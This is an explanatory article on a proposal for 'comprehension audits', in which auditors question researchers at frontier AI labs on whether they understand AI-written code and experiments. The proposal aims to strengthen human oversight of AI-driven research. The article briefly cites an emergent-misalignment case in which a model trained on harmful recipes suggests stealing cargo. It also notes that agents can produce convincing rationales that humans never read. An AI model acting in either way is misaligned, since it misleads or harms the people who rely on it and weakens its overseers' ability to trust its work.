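Nobody can fully explain why a frontier model behaves as it does, but developers used to know how they had built their models, because they wrote the code and ran the experiments themselves. AI systems now do much of this work. If an agent writes a training program, tests it and summarises the results, the researcher who approves the program may know little about it beyond the summary.

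*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that independent auditors question the people responsible for a piece of AI-assisted research to find out whether they understand it. If they failed this *comprehension audit*, the company would have to pause any release that depends on the work.

### How much of the research AI now does

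Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer now adds eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this figure overstates the productivity gain because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. But the quantity is itself a problem for reviewers, and Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck. One employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

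By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every workday of human labour, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). People had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. But the estimated share of tasks of this length that agents completed without human help rose from 13% in March to 35% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

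In September, Anthropic published figures on how much of its research AI does and how well people oversee it, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Claude "led" about 26% of the research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from a high-level request while a person supervises and approves the result, which the person can do without understanding it. Claude also produced the ratings, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Each week, Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 records of agents' work, and people review about 50 of them.

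None of these figures measures what the researchers understand. Bodkin and colleagues consider the rate of human intervention the closest substitute, but a researcher may intervene because a program crashed, without reading any of it. If the rate falls, the agents may have improved or the researchers may have stopped looking. Asking the researchers whether they understand the work wouldn't settle the matter, because AI tools can leave scientists believing they understand more than they do, as Messeri and Crockett (2024) argue in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*.

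### How an audit works

Auditors examine one *contribution* at a time, meaning a piece of work that changes the company's products or beliefs, such as a new training dataset or a completed experiment. A contribution may include hundreds of code changes or agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the result is responsible for all of it, including the parts AI did.

The auditors spend months inside the company, with access to its code and documents, and need about as much expertise as the researchers. They select some contributions at random and others because they are important or show signs of inattention. They study the code, the results and the records of past decisions without telling the people responsible for each contribution. If they find good evidence of understanding, or little risk, they can stop there and write a short report explaining why, unless they selected the contribution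 at random.

The company then gets short notice of a meeting. Bodkin and colleagues don't specify a number of days, but it should be too few for people to learn what they should already know. If the meeting doesn't happen in time, the company has to treat the contribution as a failure until it does.

The meeting, which might last 90 minutes, resembles the oral defence of a doctoral thesis. It is an *unaided check*, a test of understanding taken without AI assistance. Contributors may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse them or answer questions. They must also say when an answer relies on something they learned after finishing the work.

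Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the questioning with a fictional case. A team has a program that tries different training settings, scores the resulting models and automatically passes the best one to other teams. AI agents wrote about 70% of the code. The team leader explains the design well and says the program excludes any run that stops early. When the auditor asks to see where this happens, a colleague opens the code and finds that the program instead fills in missing scores with the median score from completed runs. A run that stopped before its safety test could therefore rank above runs that had completed it. Nobody on the team knows whether this has ever happened, so the team fails. With a written questionnaire, the auditor might have accepted the leader's first answer.

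There are three possible grades:

- A *pass* means that at least one contributor could adequately answer each question about the important aspects of the work. Different people can answer different questions.
- A *conditional pass* covers a gap in a less critical part, or one that opened because an expert left. The team gets a deadline for closing it.
- A *failure* means that people lacked important knowledge or showed a general pattern of poor understanding. One critical gap is enough.

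The contributors can correct a draft of the report and then appeal to a review board, which might be a regulator, an accrediting body or an internal oversight team. The board should rely mainly on the record of the original meeting, because the contributors could study before a second one. Restrictions stay in place during an appeal.

After a failure, the company must pause every release that depends on the contribution, including releases for internal use, until the auditors confirm that the team has fixed the problem. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw the affected releases.

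Such a pause wouldn't necessarily slow the company's research. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the workloads OpenAI analysed, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in a week, but about 85% of the freed capacity went to other models. A comprehension audit could keep poorly understood work out of a release while researchers continued with other projects, but it would be much less useful for slowing AI development as a whole.

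### What contributors don't have to understand

The audit requires a different depth of understanding for different aspects of the work.

| Tier | Aspects covered | What contributors have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Architecture and design, how the software behaves, the process followed | They can explain the choices, the datasets, the ways the software can fail and the reasons for changes |
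| Familiarity | Key findings, analysis of results | They know what the results were, how the team obtained them and what looked odd |
| Limited | The model's internals, root causes of its behaviour | They know no less than is usual in the industry |

The last row exempts contributors from explaining why a model behaves as it does, because otherwise every team working on a frontier model would fail.

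But the exemption leaves out much of what matters for alignment. The model that learned from harmful seafood recipes went on to suggest stealing cargo from ships. Its developers could have explained where the recipes came from, how they trained the model and how it scored on standard tests without any idea what it would say about the sea, so passing the audit is weak evidence that a model is aligned.

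The audit can still cover human decisions that lead to misalignment. Auditors can ask what the training data contains, what behaviour the training rewards and which situations the tests left out. If a company had bought those recipes from a supplier and nobody had looked at them, the team should fail the question about training data. That result would be useful, even though a better-informed team might not have predicted the cargo theft either.

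The industry's usual level of knowledge is also an unstable standard. If researchers leave more of the thinking to AI, that level could fall, and auditors would expect less each year. A written list of established findings, such as emergent misalignment, would help prevent this.

Contributors can also pass despite poor scientific judgement. In a second fictional case, an engineer gets an odd result while testing a model about to be released. The engineer reruns the test with a different random seed on another machine, gets normal scores and reports only those. Under questioning, the engineer can list three possible causes of the odd result but can't justify leaving it out, and had not entered it in the bug tracker. The team still passes, because the engineer knew what had happened and could reason about it.

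Bodkin and colleagues keep errors of judgement separate so that a failure has a clear meaning and researchers have less reason to hide mistakes. But judging whether evidence is good enough requires the evaluation level of understanding, and the decision to release a model depends on that judgement. A pass shows that the team has reached the comprehension level, and perhaps the application level, on its own work. The company would still need an independent validator to examine the evidence.

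An audit that asks only about the code's purpose, and not about the code itself, can miss gaps in a team's understanding. The team in the first case understood its problem well but didn't know what its program did with unfinished runs. Anthropic found that success with its coding agent depended on how well people understood the problem they wanted to solve, and not on whether they had trained as programmers, but completing a task is different from noticing a hidden fault in the work.

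### How many audits are enough

Auditors can examine only a small share of a company's work, so they need to know how many audits would reveal a widespread problem. Suppose that a share p of all contributions would fail, and that auditors select n of them at random. Each one has a probability of 1 − p of passing, so the probability that all n pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability of finding at least one failure is therefore

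D = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Solving for n gives the number of audits needed for a chosen detection probability D, rounded up to a whole number:

n = ln(1 − D) / ln(1 − p)

If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, the company needs 17 audits for a 99% chance of finding at least one failure (ln(0.01) / ln(0.75) = 16.008, rounded up).

This assumes that auditors recognise every failure. If they notice only a share s of the real failures, each audit has a probability of ps of finding one, and the formula becomes

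n = ln(1 − D) / ln(1 − ps)

With s at 60%, the chance per audit in the same example falls from 25% to 15%, and the company needs 29 audits.

| Share of contributions that would fail | Audits for 90% detection, if auditors notice every failure | If they notice 60% | Audits for 99% detection, if auditors notice every failure | If they notice 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 76 | 90 | 152 |
| 10% | 22 | 38 | 44 | 75 |
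| 25% | 9 | 15 | 17 | 29 |

The 60% detection rate is only an illustration, because nobody knows how often auditors would notice a real lack of understanding. The rate affects how to interpret a clean record. If auditors notice every case, 17 passes in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 16%, at 95% confidence. If they notice 60% of cases, the limit rises to about 27%.

Auditors may also fail people who do understand their work. If they wrongly failed 5% of sound contributions, 17 audits of a company with no problem would have a 58% chance of producing at least one failure. The appeal process matters a great deal because a failure could pause releases.

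The formula also treats failures as independent, but one careless team may produce many of them. Suppose a quarter of teams understand nothing they approve and the rest understand everything. If all 17 audits covered only five randomly chosen teams, the chance of finding a failure would be about 76%, not 99%. Auditors should therefore spread their random selections across teams.

Auditors can find problems sooner by selecting work that shows signs of inattention, especially when failures are rare. But they can't use those results to estimate how common failures are, because they chose work where they expected to find them. Bodkin and colleagues recommend using both methods and reporting the results separately.

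### What code review shows about attention

To select suspicious contributions, auditors need signs of inattention that they can measure cheaply. Bodkin and colleagues suggest five kinds of evidence:

- how concrete people's instructions to agents are
- how much they question the agents
- how often and how long they inspect the output
- how complete and accurate the documentation is, and how much people revise it
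- how often people review code, how quickly, and how much they comment

The first four depend mostly on private records of people working with agents, which Bodkin and colleagues did not have. They could study code review because many AI developers publish their code and their discussions of it. Their study covers 2,135 repositories from 224 organisations and compares the first quarter of 2024 with the nine months to June 2026. In most of these projects, programmers submit a batch of changes, called a *pull request*, which a colleague can review and comment on before it becomes part of the program.

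The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in early 2024. By then, at least 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI. The share that used AI is probably higher, since many AI tools leave no trace.

| Merged pull requests | Reviewed by another person, early 2024 | Reviewed, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines reviewed, early 2024 | Comments, June 2026 |
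|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trace of AI | 77–78% | 79% | 3.9–4.1 | 1.8 |
| Traces of AI | None detected | 71% | None detected | 1.4 |
| From bulk accounts | 44–55% | 20% | 1.4–2.2 | 0.8 |

The bulk accounts are 42 accounts that had at least 300 pull requests merged in a single quarter. Their review rate fell much less in repositories that were active throughout the study, where it was still 44% in June 2026. Much of the drop in the table therefore seems to come from newer or less active projects. The gap in review rates between work with and without traces of AI also disappears when repositories are weighted by their number of regular contributors.

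The fall in comments per line is more consistent, but it comes mostly from longer pull requests rather than fewer comments. The monthly totals in the paper imply that the average reviewed pull request without traces of AI grew from about 370 lines to about 600, while comments per pull request fell from 1.45 to 1.10. Pull requests with traces of AI received about as many comments each (1.11) but averaged about 770 lines.

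Reviewers' comments have not kept up with the volume of code, perhaps because reviewers read less carefully. But an AI reviewer may already have caught the trivial mistakes, leaving people less to point out. The line counts also include files that software generates automatically, which nobody needs to read closely. Even in early 2024, a lack of comments didn't show whether a reviewer had studied a pull request for an hour or approved it without opening it.

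The data also come from public projects, and frontier companies may review their private code differently. Bodkin and colleagues think the decline suggests reduced attention. They also warn that stable figures wouldn't prove good understanding, nor would worse figures prove a lack of it. Comment rates are therefore a reasonable way to choose which work to audit, but they are weak grounds for pausing a release.

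### Cost, cramming and blame

The meetings themselves would take little of a company's time. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time (roughly 45 per audit) and 150 hours of staff time (roughly 7 per audit). This estimate leaves out the work of onboarding the auditors and giving them access to internal systems, and the time researchers would spend studying work they would otherwise have approved at a glance. That studying could easily take the most time, but it is also the purpose of the audits. A shortage of auditors may be harder to overcome, because the companies would like to hire anyone able to question frontier researchers about their work.

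People might also cram by studying the selected code the night before the meeting. They would then understand that code, but the auditors want to use the result to judge the many contributions they didn't select, which nobody crammed for. Short notice and follow-up questions make cramming harder. Auditors also look for records showing that people understood the work when they approved it. These records may become less useful, since an agent can write a convincing account of why a team made a decision, whether or not anyone on the team read that account.

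Companies may also blame individual researchers for losing track of work that management told them to hand over to AI. The proposal therefore makes understanding a shared responsibility, makes an executive responsible for fixing failures, and forbids disciplinary action against the people questioned. This protection may weaken one of the expected benefits. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. Researchers who face no personal consequences may feel less accountable, although most would still want to avoid delaying a release. Protecting them is probably still worthwhile, because people who fear punishment have more reason to bluff.

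### Competition and access

A company under pressure from competitors could weaken the audits by choosing lenient auditors or narrowing what counts as a failure. The proposed safeguards are independent auditors, published reports and, eventually, a legal requirement for every leading developer. These companies might accept such a requirement despite their rivalry. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's chief scientist had called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as its internal risk assessment teams. Bodkin and colleagues note that neither company has committed to testing what its staff understand.

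METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up the company's research. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. A published comprehension audit might similarly reveal a team's grade but not the questions or answers, so the public couldn't tell whether the audit was demanding. A regulator or review board would need to see the full record.

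### Whether AI could do the reviewing

If AI writes code faster than people can read it, companies could have AI review it too, as Anthropic already does. An automated Claude reviewer checks every proposed change, and Anthropic estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. The company's engineers had missed all of those bugs, so the tool adds to human review. But the estimate doesn't show how many mistakes the tool would miss that engineers do catch, which a company would need to know before replacing human reviewers.

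Bodkin and colleagues argue that AI review shouldn't replace human understanding until someone has made a strong case that it is safe. A critic could reply that nobody has proved human review adequate either, and that the programmers in their own study approve long pull requests with hardly a comment. Whether AI review is enough probably depends on the work. Tests can establish most of what matters about a program that only has to run faster, but they can't establish whether an experiment supports its conclusion. An AI reviewer may also share the blind spots of the AI that did the work if both are based on the same model.

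A company that relied on AI review would still need people who understood the reviewing system. A comprehension audit could test them instead of the people who wrote each change, which would be far less work.

### What a pilot would have to measure

No company has reported running a comprehension audit, so there is no evidence yet that auditors can tell which researchers understand their work. Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month pilot of 22 audits at a frontier company, run by two auditors who could not stop a release. The auditors would count minor gaps in knowledge as well as failures, because the pilot might produce few failures. If a tenth of contributions would fail and the auditors noticed every failure, the pilot would have a 90% chance of finding at least one.

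One proposed measure of success is that two auditors who grade separately agree at least 90% of the time. This is easier to achieve than it sounds if most people pass. Two auditors who each marked a random 5% of areas as deficient would agree 90.5% of the time without learning anything about the researchers. The pilot should therefore also report how often the auditors agree on which areas are deficient.

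Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that if the auditors find no gaps, the pilot can't show whether the staff are well informed or the test is too easy. The company could help distinguish the two by asking volunteers to present another team's work after studying only an AI-written summary, and mixing these meetings with genuine ones. The auditors would need to come from outside and not know who had done the work, so the company would have to remove names from the records they read. The share of volunteers who passed would give a first estimate of how often the audit misses a lack of understanding.
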